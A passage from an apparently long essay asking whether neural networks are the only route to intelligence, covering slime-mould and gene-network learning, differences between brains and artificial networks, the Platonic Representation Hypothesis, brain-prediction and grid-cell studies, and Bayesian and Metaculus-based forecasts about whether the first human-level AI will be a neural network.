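The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It can spread over many centimetres, pumping fluid through a network of tubes. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it could solve a maze. They placed pieces of slime mould throughout a small plastic maze, where the pieces merged and filled every corridor, and then put food at two points. Within hours the slime mould had withdrawn from the dead ends and formed a thick tube between the two pieces of food. It always took the shorter route when that route was about a fifth shorter than the other, but took each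 about equally often when the difference was only about 2 per cent.

A later model of the experiment shows how this can happen without planning. Fluid flows more easily through short, wide tubes, and tubes that carry more fluid grow wider while the others shrink. Suppose two equally wide tubes connect the food sources, and one is twice as long as the other. The short tube carries twice as much fluid. If each tube's capacity then adjusts to match its flow, the short tube has twice the capacity as well as half the length, so it carries four times as much. After the next adjustment the ratio is eight to one, then sixteen to one, and the long tube soon disappears.

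In 2010 Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues tried a harder problem. They arranged 36 pieces of food like the cities around Tokyo and put a slime mould at Tokyo's position. Over about a day, the slime mould linked the food into a network. The slime moulds' networks were on average 1.75 times as long as the shortest network linking the cities, compared with about 1.8 for the real railway, and the routes between cities were about as direct. The railway was sturdier, since cutting one link at random would isolate part of it about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the slime moulds' networks. The 14 per cent figure comes from a version of the experiment that used light, which slime moulds avoid, to imitate mountains and coastlines.

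Both experiments show an organism solving a problem, but not that it learned anything. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour tested for habituation, a simple form of learning in which an organism stops responding to something harmless. Slime moulds had to cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. Some had a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds normally avoid. These crossed slowly at first, but by the sixth day they were as fast as those with a plain bridge. After two days without the substance, they were wary of it again. Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and vice versa, so they weren't simply tired or insensitive to everything.

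This meets the usual tests for habituation in animals, though the mechanism may be very simple. In 2019 Dussutour's group found that slime moulds absorb salt while they are getting used to it. Forcing untrained slime moulds to take up salt for two hours produced the same habituation, so the stored salt seems to be the memory. It is hard to see how an organism could use such a system to remember thousands of unrelated things.

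### Learning in gene networks

Genes can switch one another on and off, and biologists model these influences as gene regulatory networks. Solé and Seoane point out that the genes in these models often resemble McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. Each gene adds up the positive and negative influences on it and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold.

Two such genes are enough for a simple form of Pavlov's experiment, in which a dog learns to salivate at a bell that used to come with food. Let $F$ be 1 when food is present and $B$ be 1 when the bell rings. A memory gene $M$ and a response gene $R$ become active at the next step under these conditions:

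$$M:\; F + B + 2M > 1.5 \qquad\qquad R:\; 2F + B + M > 1.5$$

At first both genes are inactive. Food alone makes the second sum 2, so the cell responds, while the bell alone makes it 1, so the cell doesn't. When food and bell come together, the first sum is 2 and the memory gene switches on. It stays on because its own activity contributes 2 to its sum. If the bell now sounds alone, the second sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and the cell responds. The cell stores the memory by keeping a gene active, without changing any of the weights.

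Surama Biswas, Michael Levin and colleagues looked for this sort of behaviour in dozens of published models of real gene networks. They searched each model for a response that one stimulus triggered and another didn't, presented the two stimuli together, and then tested whether the second alone would trigger the response. Some of the models showed associative learning, and many showed other kinds of memory. A 2023 follow-up found that random networks behaved differently, so the result doesn't hold for just any network.

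These studies were simulations, so they show that the equations biologists use for gene networks allow learning, but not that cells learn in this way. In 2014 researchers in China built a Pavlovian circuit of genes into living *Escherichia coli* bacteria, which shows that real genes can do this when engineers arrange them suitably. In 2019 Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues reported that amoebae can learn an association without being engineered. Amoebae in an electric field normally crawl towards the negative electrode. After the researchers had placed an attractive chemical at the positive electrode, many of the amoebae later crawled that way in response to the field alone, for 44 minutes on average. If other laboratories confirm this, single cells can learn associations without neurons, but the experiment doesn't show that gene networks are responsible.

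### Natural selection

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and immune systems without using neurons. Its results look so intelligent that in 1802 the theologian William Paley took them as proof of a designer. The historical claim concerns systems that *appear* intelligent, so there is a serious case for including natural selection.

It also resembles learning in a precise sense. If a type of organism has share $p$ of a population and fitness $f$, and the average fitness is $\bar f$, its share in the next generation is

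$$p' = \frac{p f}{\bar f}.$$

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, has the same form, with $p$ as the probability of a hypothesis and $f$ as how strongly the hypothesis predicted the evidence. A type that starts at 1 per cent of the population and leaves 10 per cent more offspring than its rivals makes up 99.3 per cent after 100 generations. Likewise, a hypothesis that starts at a probability of 1 per cent reaches 99.3 per cent after 100 observations if it assigns each one a probability 10 per cent higher than its rivals do.

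The main objection to counting natural selection as intelligent is that it can't look ahead. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the larynx runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and goes back up. A designer would have moved the nerve, but each small change had to work at the time, and no such change led to the shorter route. Natural selection also doesn't behave as an animal does, since it only changes which organisms exist.

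Someone who excludes natural selection for these reasons can keep the general-systems claim only by restricting it to individual systems that act. Without that restriction, natural selection is the broadest exception, because it has solved problems of flight, vision, disease and brain design.

### Are these things intelligent?

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks living systems without neurons can be intelligent. In his view intelligence comes in degrees, and the test is whether it helps to treat a system as pursuing goals. He likes William James's description of intelligence as reaching the same end by different means. In one of his laboratory's experiments, tadpoles whose eyes and other facial parts started out in the wrong places still grew into largely normal frogs, because the parts moved along unusual paths until the face was roughly right. He and Daniel Dennett made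 the general case in a 2020 essay, *Cognition All the Way Down*, which extends Dennett's intentional stance from chess programs to cells and tissues.

*Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) reviews objections to attributing cognition to systems without neurons. On the traditional view, cognition involves forming and using internal representations of the world, which a slime mould's tubes may not do. Alejandro Fábregas-Tejeda and Matthew Sims worry that if any response or regulation counts as cognition, the word no longer distinguishes thinking from digestion. But they also don't want to restrict cognition to animals with brains by definition, and think biologists should investigate where it begins. Nejad Kourki prefers the term "coordination" and suggests reserving "cognition" for fairly rapid, reversible processes. This would exclude much of what Levin finds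 interesting, such as the growth of a face.

This dispute is partly about how to use the word "intelligent", but the experiments show that learning, in at least its simplest form, does not require neurons, and neither does finding a short route. The critics have a strong case about breadth. Whether or not we call them all intelligent, nobody has shown a slime mould or a cell solving anything like the range of problems that a crow can solve.

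A defender of neural networks can also reply that gene networks *are* neural networks, since they obey similar equations and threshold units can form any logical circuit, whether they are neurons or genes. But accepting this reply means giving up the idea that neurons are special. The claim is then about networks of simple units that influence one another, and whether to call all of these "neural networks" is a separate question. The reply also doesn't fit the slime mould well. Its tubes grow stronger with use, rather like synapses, but no part of the slime mould model adds up signals and compares them with a threshold.

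### Why animals that move have neurons

Gene networks and networks of neurons can follow similar equations but run at very different speeds. A gene typically takes many minutes to affect another gene, because the cell has to make a protein first, while a neuron can affect another within a few milliseconds. A calculation of 100 steps would take a gene network about 33 hours at 20 minutes a step, but would take neurons half a second at 5 milliseconds a step.

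The difference grows with distance. A molecule diffusing through water takes roughly $x^2/2D$ to travel a distance $x$, where $D$ is about $10^{-9}$ square metres per second for a small molecule. It crosses a cell a hundredth of a millimetre wide in about 0.05 seconds, but would take about 16 years to travel one metre. Blood carries hormones much faster, but it carries them throughout the body. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal one metre in about a hundredth of a second and deliver it to particular cells.

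Speed alone is not enough. A Venus flytrap has fast electrical signals without neurons, and it snaps shut when an insect touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds, but it can't easily learn to respond to something else. An animal's neurons carry signals quickly over long distances, and they also have a huge number of connections that experience can adjust individually.

This combination is especially valuable to an animal that moves, because the scene changes with every movement and food may be moving too. Solé and Seoane describe the "moving hypothesis" that brains evolved because animals began to explore actively. Sea squirts fit this hypothesis. The larva swims with a simple brain, then attaches itself to a rock for life and breaks down much of its nervous system. Sponges stay in one place, and Sachkova notes that they have done well without neurons.

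Much of this reasoning does not apply to machines. A computer's wires carry signals far faster than nerves do, whatever program it is running, and a conventional program can look up any item in its memory almost instantly. Engineers also don't have to build signalling systems out of living cells, as evolution did. But having many connections that experience can adjust is useful in machines too, and artificial neural networks share this feature with brains.

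Solé and Seoane are more impressed by the parallels between brains and machines. They argue that both face a limited range of workable designs, although they accept that some similarities come from engineers imitating brains. One of their examples is Rent's rule, which relates the number of elements in part of a circuit to the number of connections it has with the rest. In both brains and computer chips, a part with ten times as many elements has only about 6.3 times as many outside connections. This convergence is real, and engineers probably didn't copy it from brains. But these are ordinary chips, which can run a chess search or a theorem prover as well as a neural network, so the rule seems to be better evidence about the constraints on wiring than about how to produce intelligence.

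## Whether brains and artificial networks are the same kind of thing

The argument that evolution and engineers both arrived at neural networks requires brains and artificial networks to be the same kind of thing. If they share only a name, evolution and engineers found different things and did not converge. Brains and artificial networks clearly differ in detail, so the dispute is about which differences matter.

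### Four differences

An artificial unit adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, while a neuron in the cortex does much more. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. This took about 1,000 units in five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) gives the same range of layers for the complexity of a single neuron.

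Much of the difficulty in imitating the neuron came from one type of receptor, called NMDA, which makes the effect of one input depend on whether nearby inputs are active. Without it, a single middle layer was enough. The number of layers also depends on the design of the imitating network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues imitated the same simulated neuron with a design that has slowly fading memories built in. It needed fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, slightly fewer than the network that reads handwritten digits. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* suggests that many neurons are better thought of as deep networks themselves. If so, the brain is still a network, but a bigger one than its neuron count implies.

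The difference in learning is harder to dismiss. In the earlier example of backpropagation, a chain of two weights produced an output that was too high. To calculate the correction to the first weight, the algorithm had to multiply by the second, which was 3. There is no obvious way for a synapse to be adjusted according to the strength of another synapse further along. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together, which requires only local information. But in the example, Hebb's rule would strengthen both connections even though the output is already too high.

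A brain could get around this in several ways. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the later weights in the backward calculation with fixed random numbers. With 1 in place of 3, the slope for the first weight is 1, which is the wrong size but the right direction. Their networks still learned, partly because the forward weights came to roughly agree with the random ones. However, this and similar methods did far worse than backpropagation when Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried them on ImageNet in 2018.

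Language models also need far more words than children do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on realistic amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. On tests of grammar and basic understanding in the first BabyLM contest, the best networks trained on 100 million words beat some models trained on trillions, though they could do far less than a chatbot. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, so counting words understates what they learn from.

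The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Training GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, roughly 370 times as much. Phones already run small neural networks on less than 20 watts, although Srikanth Ramaswamy, a neuroscientist at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine that no neural network could ever operate on 20. Leaving out training also changes the comparison. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds, although long reasoning tasks take far more. It also isn't clear whether to count hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of the brain's training, which would raise the brain's total.

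### Which features count

Matthew Cobb, a historian of science at the University of Manchester, thinks brains and artificial networks are different kinds of thing. He told Quanta Magazine that McCulloch and Pitts's account of the nervous system is "complete rubbish". One of his examples is a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that signals when the body has stretched too far. It fires faster the more the maggot stretches, so its signal is graded instead of yes or no. This is a good objection to the perceptron, but modern artificial units also give graded outputs.

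Brains also have features with no standard counterpart in AI. Some neurons release neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through a region and change the behaviour of many cells for seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine says you would have no idea where to put them in an artificial network. Ramaswamy is more hopeful and has proposed giving networks similar signals to help them keep learning. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, describes AI as "discovering new routes to intelligence". If he is right, there are already at least two routes, and they count as one only if brains and artificial networks are treated as versions of the same route.

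Sejnowski, a pioneer of computational neuroscience, treats brains and artificial networks as the same kind of thing in *Are brains and AI converging?* (2024). He says that research on both rests on the same principles: many units working in parallel, high connectivity, and learning from data and experience. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that researchers in both fields assume that connection strengths store information, but says that much of AI's recent progress came from ideas that departed from neuroscience. Randall O'Reilly, who works in both fields, told Discover Magazine in *AI and the Human Brain* that the resemblance between units and neurons is "not just an analogy or a metaphor".

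Some of Sejnowski's parallels are suggestive but untested, such as his comparison between a transformer producing one word after another and a loop of brain regions that produces sequences of movements. Temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between the reward it predicted and what happens next, is a better parallel. Engineers took the idea from research on animal behaviour. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave as the method predicts. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, but after training they fire at the signal that predicts the juice, and they go quiet if the juice doesn't arrive. This is a real match between brains and machines, but it isn't specific to neural networks, because temporal difference learning also works with a plain table of values.

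### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Brains and artificial networks might also represent the world in similar ways, even if their parts differ. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same pattern of similarities, which reflects the statistics of the world. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows of the same objects.

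To measure agreement, they find each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks and calculate what share of them match. With $n$ items, the score is

$$S = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{nk},$$

where $m_1$ is the number of neighbours that the first item has in common in the two networks, $m_2$ is the number for the second item, and so on.

Suppose each network gives every item one number instead of a long list. An image network puts a cat at 0, a dog at 1, a horse at 3, a car at 8 and a bus at 10. A text network puts them at 0, 1, 5, 7 and 8. With $k = 2$, the neighbours are:

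| Item | In the image network | In the text network | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, horse | Dog, horse | 1 |
| Dog | Cat, horse | Cat, horse | 1 |
| Horse | Dog, cat | Car, bus | 0 |
| Car | Bus, horse | Bus, horse | 1 |
| Bus | Car, horse | Car, horse | 1 |

The average is 0.8. Two networks with nothing in common would average 0.5, because each item has only four possible neighbours.

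Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They then gave Wikipedia pictures to image networks and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations of the captions resembled the image networks' representations of the pictures, although neither kind of model had necessarily been trained on pictures and text together. More detailed captions also increased the resemblance.

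But the score comparing picture and text networks reached only 0.16 out of 1. This means that, on average, the two kinds of network shared 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours. With about 1,000 items in the test, they would share about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

Huh and colleagues also offer an idealised explanation of why networks might converge. Suppose 1 per cent of scenes contain a boat, 2 per cent contain the sea, and 0.8 per cent contain both. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.02 per cent of scenes. The actual figure is 40 times as high, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 3.7, is their pointwise mutual information. Huh and colleagues show that certain networks, trained to recognise which things occur close together, learn to measure similarity by this quantity,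 apart from a constant. If pictures and text recorded exactly the same events, the ratio would be the same in both, so both networks would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions don't match exactly, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a statement such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph.

This explanation doesn't depend on anything special about neural networks, because the figure for boats and the sea comes from counting, which doesn't require one. If the world's statistics determine the best representation, any good enough learner, neural network or not, should approach it. The hypothesis could therefore explain why brains and artificial networks represent things alike even if they are quite different kinds of system.

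### Later tests of the hypothesis

Some later work supports at least part of the hypothesis. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell learned to translate the lists of numbers one model uses for representing text into another model's, without any matched examples. This would hardly be possible if the models arranged their inputs in unrelated ways. But both models had learned from text, so the result is weaker evidence about models of pictures, and weaker still about brains.

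The link between pictures and text looks weaker in larger tests. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million items. The tendency for better language models to match image networks more closely weakened as the number of items grew. Among 1,000 pictures, a cat's nearest neighbours may be whatever other animals are included. Among a million, two networks have to place the same cats close together to match, and sorting pictures into the same rough categories is no longer enough.

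The measure also ignores distances. In the example, the image network could move the car to 800 and the bus to 802, and the score would still be 0.8 because every item would keep the same neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised explanation also predicts agreement about distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) studies which items are related separately from how far apart they are. Huh and colleagues also tried another common measure, centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole pattern of similarities, but they found only "a very weak trend", as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes.

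Agreeing on which items are neighbours is much less than sharing a model of reality, and most of the evidence concerns pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for systems that predict the results of actions. This is a significant gap in any comparison with animals.

### Predicting brain activity

A more direct test is whether an artificial network can predict brain activity. Researchers show the same sentences to people and to a language model, then fit weighted sums of the model's internal numbers to the brain recordings for some sentences and test the fit on the rest. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf, Ev Fedorenko and colleagues compared 43 language models this way. On some sets of recordings, the best model captured nearly all the variation that the researchers thought any model could explain. Models that were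 better at predicting the next word were also generally better at predicting brain activity.

Similar work on vision began earlier. Networks trained to recognise images turned out to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys, even though, as The Transmitter notes, nothing required them to do the task like a brain. In a 2024 preprint, Fedorenko's team argued that the best networks and the brain converge on the same representations. Their evidence was that brain activity was easier to predict for sentences and images that different networks represented in similar ways.

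High scores can also come from how researchers divide the data. Brain signals drift slowly, so two sentences from the same passage can produce similar recordings whatever they mean. If researchers pick test sentences at random, most come from passages the formula has already been fitted to. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. With test sentences picked at random, a measure of only how close together sentences were in time beat the language models. When they kept neighbouring sentences together, which removed this shortcut, simple features such as a sentence's length and the identities of its words explained much of the models' remaining score.

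Shared data is another possible explanation. Language models learn from text that human brains produced, so any good description of that text should contain some information about how people respond to it. In 2008, Tom Mitchell and colleagues described 60 nouns by how often they appeared with 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "push", in a huge text collection. They used 58 of the nouns to fit a formula that predicted brain scans from these counts, and then predicted scans for the other two. The predictions matched the two real scans to the right nouns 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their method didn't use a neural network, so predicting brain scans successfully doesn't show that a model works in the same way as the brain.

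Most recent models are also transformers that learned to predict the next word from overlapping collections of web pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent designs. The ideal comparison would be with a system that used language equally well without a neural network. Nobody has built one, so researchers can't yet tell how much of the match comes from being a neural network and how much from being good at language.

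### Grid cells

Research on navigation can make it easier to separate the task from the solution. As a rat explores a room, each of its grid cells fires at places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. These cells help the rat track its position from its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Several teams reported that artificial networks trained on path integration developed units like grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, said this happened in networks whose activity, like a neuron's firing rate, could never be negative. These results looked like excellent evidence of convergence, because the brain and the networks seemed to have arrived at the same unusual solution independently.

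Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), trained more than 11,000 networks on the task, varying their design and training. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90 per cent of them learned it, but only about 10 per cent of those showed activity like that of grid cells. Even the 10 per cent figure was generous, because a network was counted if just one of its units showed such activity, and the researchers had concentrated on settings that earlier studies had found to work.

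Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the network had to output its position. Networks that gave coordinates, or a distance and an angle, learned the task without grid cells. Grid cells appeared when each output unit had to respond most strongly at one place and less than normal in a ring around it. The brain's place cells, which the output units were meant to imitate, don't have such a ring, and some respond at up to 20 places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave each output unit several places and varied the sizes of those places, the networks still tracked their position but no longer developed grid cells. The brain also has several sets of grid cells with different spacings, while almost all the networks that formed grids had only one set.

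Supporters of the original theory replied that it had already predicted which outputs would produce grid cells, and that the new results agreed with it. This reply defends the theory but doesn't show that training on navigation is enough to produce grid cells. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, a 2023 follow-up by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, again concluded that grid cells almost never appear unless researchers build them in by other means. Later models, including one from Schaeffer's own group, did produce several sets of grid cells when they also had to represent many positions accurately with limited activity. Artificial networks are therefore more likely to arrive at the brain's solution when they face more of the brain's constraints.

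The study also raises doubt about whether predicting brain activity well shows that a network resembles the brain. Some of these networks had few grid cells, yet they had predicted activity in a mouse's brain almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that networks with more varied activity predicted better simply because they gave the fitting procedure more patterns to combine. They caution that their evidence for this isn't yet strong, though they report that two other groups found the same relationship in monkey vision and human hearing.

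They do expect convergence at a more abstract level. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs must somehow represent round red objects, though it can spread that information over its units in countless ways. They add that non-neural systems would have such a representation too, so finding it in both a brain and a machine may reflect what apples look like more than anything specific to neural networks.

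### Where to draw the line

Any claim that neural networks are the only route to intelligence needs a definition of "neural network", and the obvious ones are either too narrow or too broad. Defining it as layers of smooth units trained by backpropagation excludes gene regulatory networks and AXIOM's mixture models, but it probably excludes brains too, which would leave the claim with no biological examples. Defining it as any set of parts that influence one another by adjustable amounts includes brains, but also gene networks, most statistical models and arguably a national economy. It would be hard to build anything intelligent that didn't meet this second definition.

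A middle definition, starting from Sejnowski's principles, would count a system as a neural network if it has many units that each combine signals from many others, if its abilities depend mostly on the strengths of the connections between those units, and if it sets most of those strengths through its own learning.

| Definition | Brains | Language models | Gene networks | AXIOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
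| Smooth layers trained by backpropagation | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| Parts that influence one another by adjustable amounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many units with mostly learned connections | Mostly | Yes | No | No |

Gene networks don't meet the third definition because natural selection, rather than learning by the cell, sets how strongly one gene affects another. AXIOM doesn't meet it because it stores what it learns as descriptions of clusters rather than as connections between units. Overmann's system meets it, although it uses neither gradient descent nor finely adjustable weights.

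This definition preserves the claim better than the others, but some nervous systems don't fit it well. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, wired in much the same way in every worm, and a newborn foal can stand within hours without learning most of the necessary connections. We could include these by counting natural selection as learning, but then gene networks, which natural selection also shaped, would qualify too.

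The definition also omits backpropagation, the clearest explanation of why engineers can train such large networks. It keeps the broad idea engineers took from the brain, so the similarity is real but did not arise independently.

Finally, anyone who adopts this definition already knows which systems it has to include and exclude, so it is a poor basis for declaring the historical record a success. It is more useful for judging a new system, if people agree on it before they know how well the system performs.

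## What convergence implies for forecasts and for rival approaches

If brains and artificial networks are similar enough to compare, their agreement is some evidence that no other practicable route to general intelligence exists. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 per cent chance that this necessity claim is true. If it is true, every independent case of intelligence has to be a neural network. If it is false, suppose each case would still have been neural half the time. After $n$ independent cases, all of them neural, the probability is

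$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5^{\,n}}.$$

One case raises it to 46 per cent, two to 63 per cent and three to 77 per cent. The result therefore depends on how many cases are independent. Counting octopuses, birds and mammals separately gives 77 per cent, while counting origins of neurons, and leaving out the comb jellies, gives 46 per cent.

The other assumption, that a case would be neural half the time anyway, matters just as much:

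| Chance that a case is neural if other routes exist | After one case | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 46% | 63% | 77% |
| 90% | 32% | 35% | 37% |

The bottom row describes a world in which neurons are the easiest way to build a clever animal out of cells. In that world, even three independent cases would barely change the forecast, because evolution would nearly always have produced neurons whether or not something else could work. Animals that move need fast, adjustable signals, while computers get speed in other ways, so this row seems at least as realistic as the middle one for the biological cases.

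Engineers also arrived at neural networks, but their case is only partly independent because they began by copying the brain. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that this starting point alone would have led them to networks, and a 40 per cent chance that they would have kept whatever worked best. If other routes exist, suppose the best method would have been neural half the time. The chance that engineers would have chosen networks is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Their choice therefore multiplies the odds that networks are the only route by 1/0.8 = 1.25, where a fully independent case would have doubled them, and the forecaster who had reached 46 per cent moves to 52 per cent.

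Even this may be too generous, because nobody chose neural networks as the candidate before looking at a brain. Suppose there are two candidate routes, and the original 30 per cent is the chance that only one of them works. Then there is a 15 per cent chance that only neural networks work, a 15 per cent chance that only the other route works, and a 70 per cent chance that both do. The first intelligent species turns out to have neurons. This rules out the possibility that only the other route works, and it would have happened half the time if both work, so the probability that neural networks are the only route is 15 / (15 + 35), which is 30 per cent again. The first case only identifies which route to ask about, so only later cases can raise the probability that it is the only one. Adding the engineers brings the figure to 35 per cent.

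So a forecaster who starts at 30 per cent should probably finish between 35 and 52 per cent. The failures of well-supported rivals such as Cyc raise the figure a little, because a workable alternative might have succeeded by now. This evidence doesn't come close to establishing the necessity claim, and anyone who reports 90 per cent or more must have started out nearly convinced or counted related cases as separate ones.

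### A lead is enough

Most forecasting questions don't depend on whether neural networks are necessary. The next-system claim requires only that they stay ahead of other approaches until somebody builds the first human-level AI.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a rival overtakes neural networks. The chance that this happens within $t$ years is $1 - 0.98^t$, or about 10 per cent over 5 years, 18 per cent over 10 and 40 per cent over 25. Two people who agree about the merits of neural networks can therefore disagree about the next-system claim because one expects human-level AI much sooner. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032 in July 2026, and at another time it was November 2030. Those dates are six and four years away, so at 2 per cent a year the chance that a rival overtakes neural networks by then is 8 to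 11 per cent.

The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but it isn't absurd given the field's history. In about 70 years the leading approach to AI has changed once or twice, depending on whether the statistical methods of the 1990s count as a separate era between symbolic AI and deep learning. That is 1.4 to 2.9 per cent a year. The sample is tiny, and each change took years to complete.

Assuming a constant rate also ignores a connection between the two questions. If human-level AI is still missing in 25 years, the most likely reason is that neural networks stalled, and a stall would push money and talented people towards other approaches. If the yearly chance of a rival taking over is 2 per cent for five years and 6 per cent for the next 20, the chance that one does so within 25 years is 74 per cent, compared with 40 per cent at a constant 2 per cent. Anyone who expects human-level AI to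 take that long should therefore be much less sure that it will be a neural network, whatever they think of today's systems.

### Google DeepMind's assumption

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. The first of their five assumptions is that the "current paradigm" will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They expect it to last beyond 2030 but argue the case in detail only up to then, because they don't think anyone can estimate the important quantities much further ahead.

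They consider two ways in which the assumption could fail. Progress might slow to a crawl before AI becomes dangerous, or a new paradigm might replace the present one. Their case against a slowdown rests on the first three of these claims, and their case against replacement mainly on the other three:

1. AI has improved over the long run because of large increases in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency.
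2. All three can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates until about 2030.
3. That growth will keep making AI meaningfully more capable.
4. The current paradigm has a big head start in expertise and investment over any newcomer.
5. While it keeps delivering progress, people have less reason to invest in alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows anything like the same promise or pace.

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s (twofold) or human genome sequencing grew after 2008 (3.3-fold). If that continues, the largest runs in 2030 would use about $2 \times 10^{29}$ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training. Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 study that looked for obstacles in electricity, chips, data and the time a signal needs to pass through a large network, and found none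 that would rule this out. They are less sure that the extra computation will make systems more capable, and say only that the balance of evidence gives the third claim "reasonable support".

The head start and the weak incentive to look elsewhere are lock-in arguments. They would hold just as well if neural networks had won by luck, so someone who thinks hardware and money explain the networks' lead can still accept DeepMind's forecast. The lack of a mature alternative is also partly a result of the head start, so the last three claims together give less support than three independent reasons would. Shah and colleagues call the argument from missing alternatives "not decisive", because science has a long record of paradigm shifts and they can't know about every line of AI research.

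Shah and colleagues also raise an objection to their own claim about incentives. If the best AI needs exponentially more computation, and therefore more money, cheaper methods become more attractive. The cost of training the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $8 billion in five years, and a method that halved the cost would save $4 billion instead of $50 million. Shah and colleagues still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment. They are probably right for the next few years, since the quickest way to save money is usually to make neural networks cheaper rather than develop a new paradigm.

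Their paradigm is also much wider than neural networks. They define it by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. They say deep learning has "played a central role", but they don't include it in the definition. Pluribus combined learning and search without a neural network, and a hugely scaled-up descendant could be the first AGI without violating the assumption.

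DeepMind gives two examples of a genuine alternative: systems that make minimal use of learning, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, and mind uploading, which means copying a person's brain into a computer. If the first human-level AI were an uploaded brain, DeepMind's assumption would be wrong, but that AI would still be a neural network. Arguments that the current paradigm will continue are therefore not quite arguments that the next system will be a neural network, though the difference is small for the systems people are building in 2026.

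### What forecasters say about deep learning

Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, is much closer to the next-system claim. Forecasters have been answering it since 2020. In November 2024 the median forecast among 267 forecasters was 95 per cent and the mean was 85 per cent. The large gains of 2025 and 2026 also came from deep learning, so forecasters are probably no less confident now.

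The gap between median and mean shows that a minority disagrees strongly. If four fifths of the forecasters said 97 per cent, for example, the rest would have to average 37 per cent to produce a mean of 85. The median implies a 5 per cent chance of something other than deep learning, and the mean implies 15 per cent. If human-level AI is six years away, these work out at about 0.9 and 2.7 per cent a year, with the illustrative 2 per cent between them.

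Forecasts on this question deserve less weight than forecasts about next year's elections. The question may not resolve for decades, so careless forecasters face no consequences for a long time, and people who forecast AGI as a hobby may be more impressed by deep learning than most. The question is also narrower than the next-system claim because it covers only deep learning. Overmann's networks, which learn by switching connections on, and an uploaded brain would both be neural networks but not deep learning. A forecaster who takes the 95 per cent at face value should therefore give the next-system claim a slightly higher probability.

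### A wager on transformers

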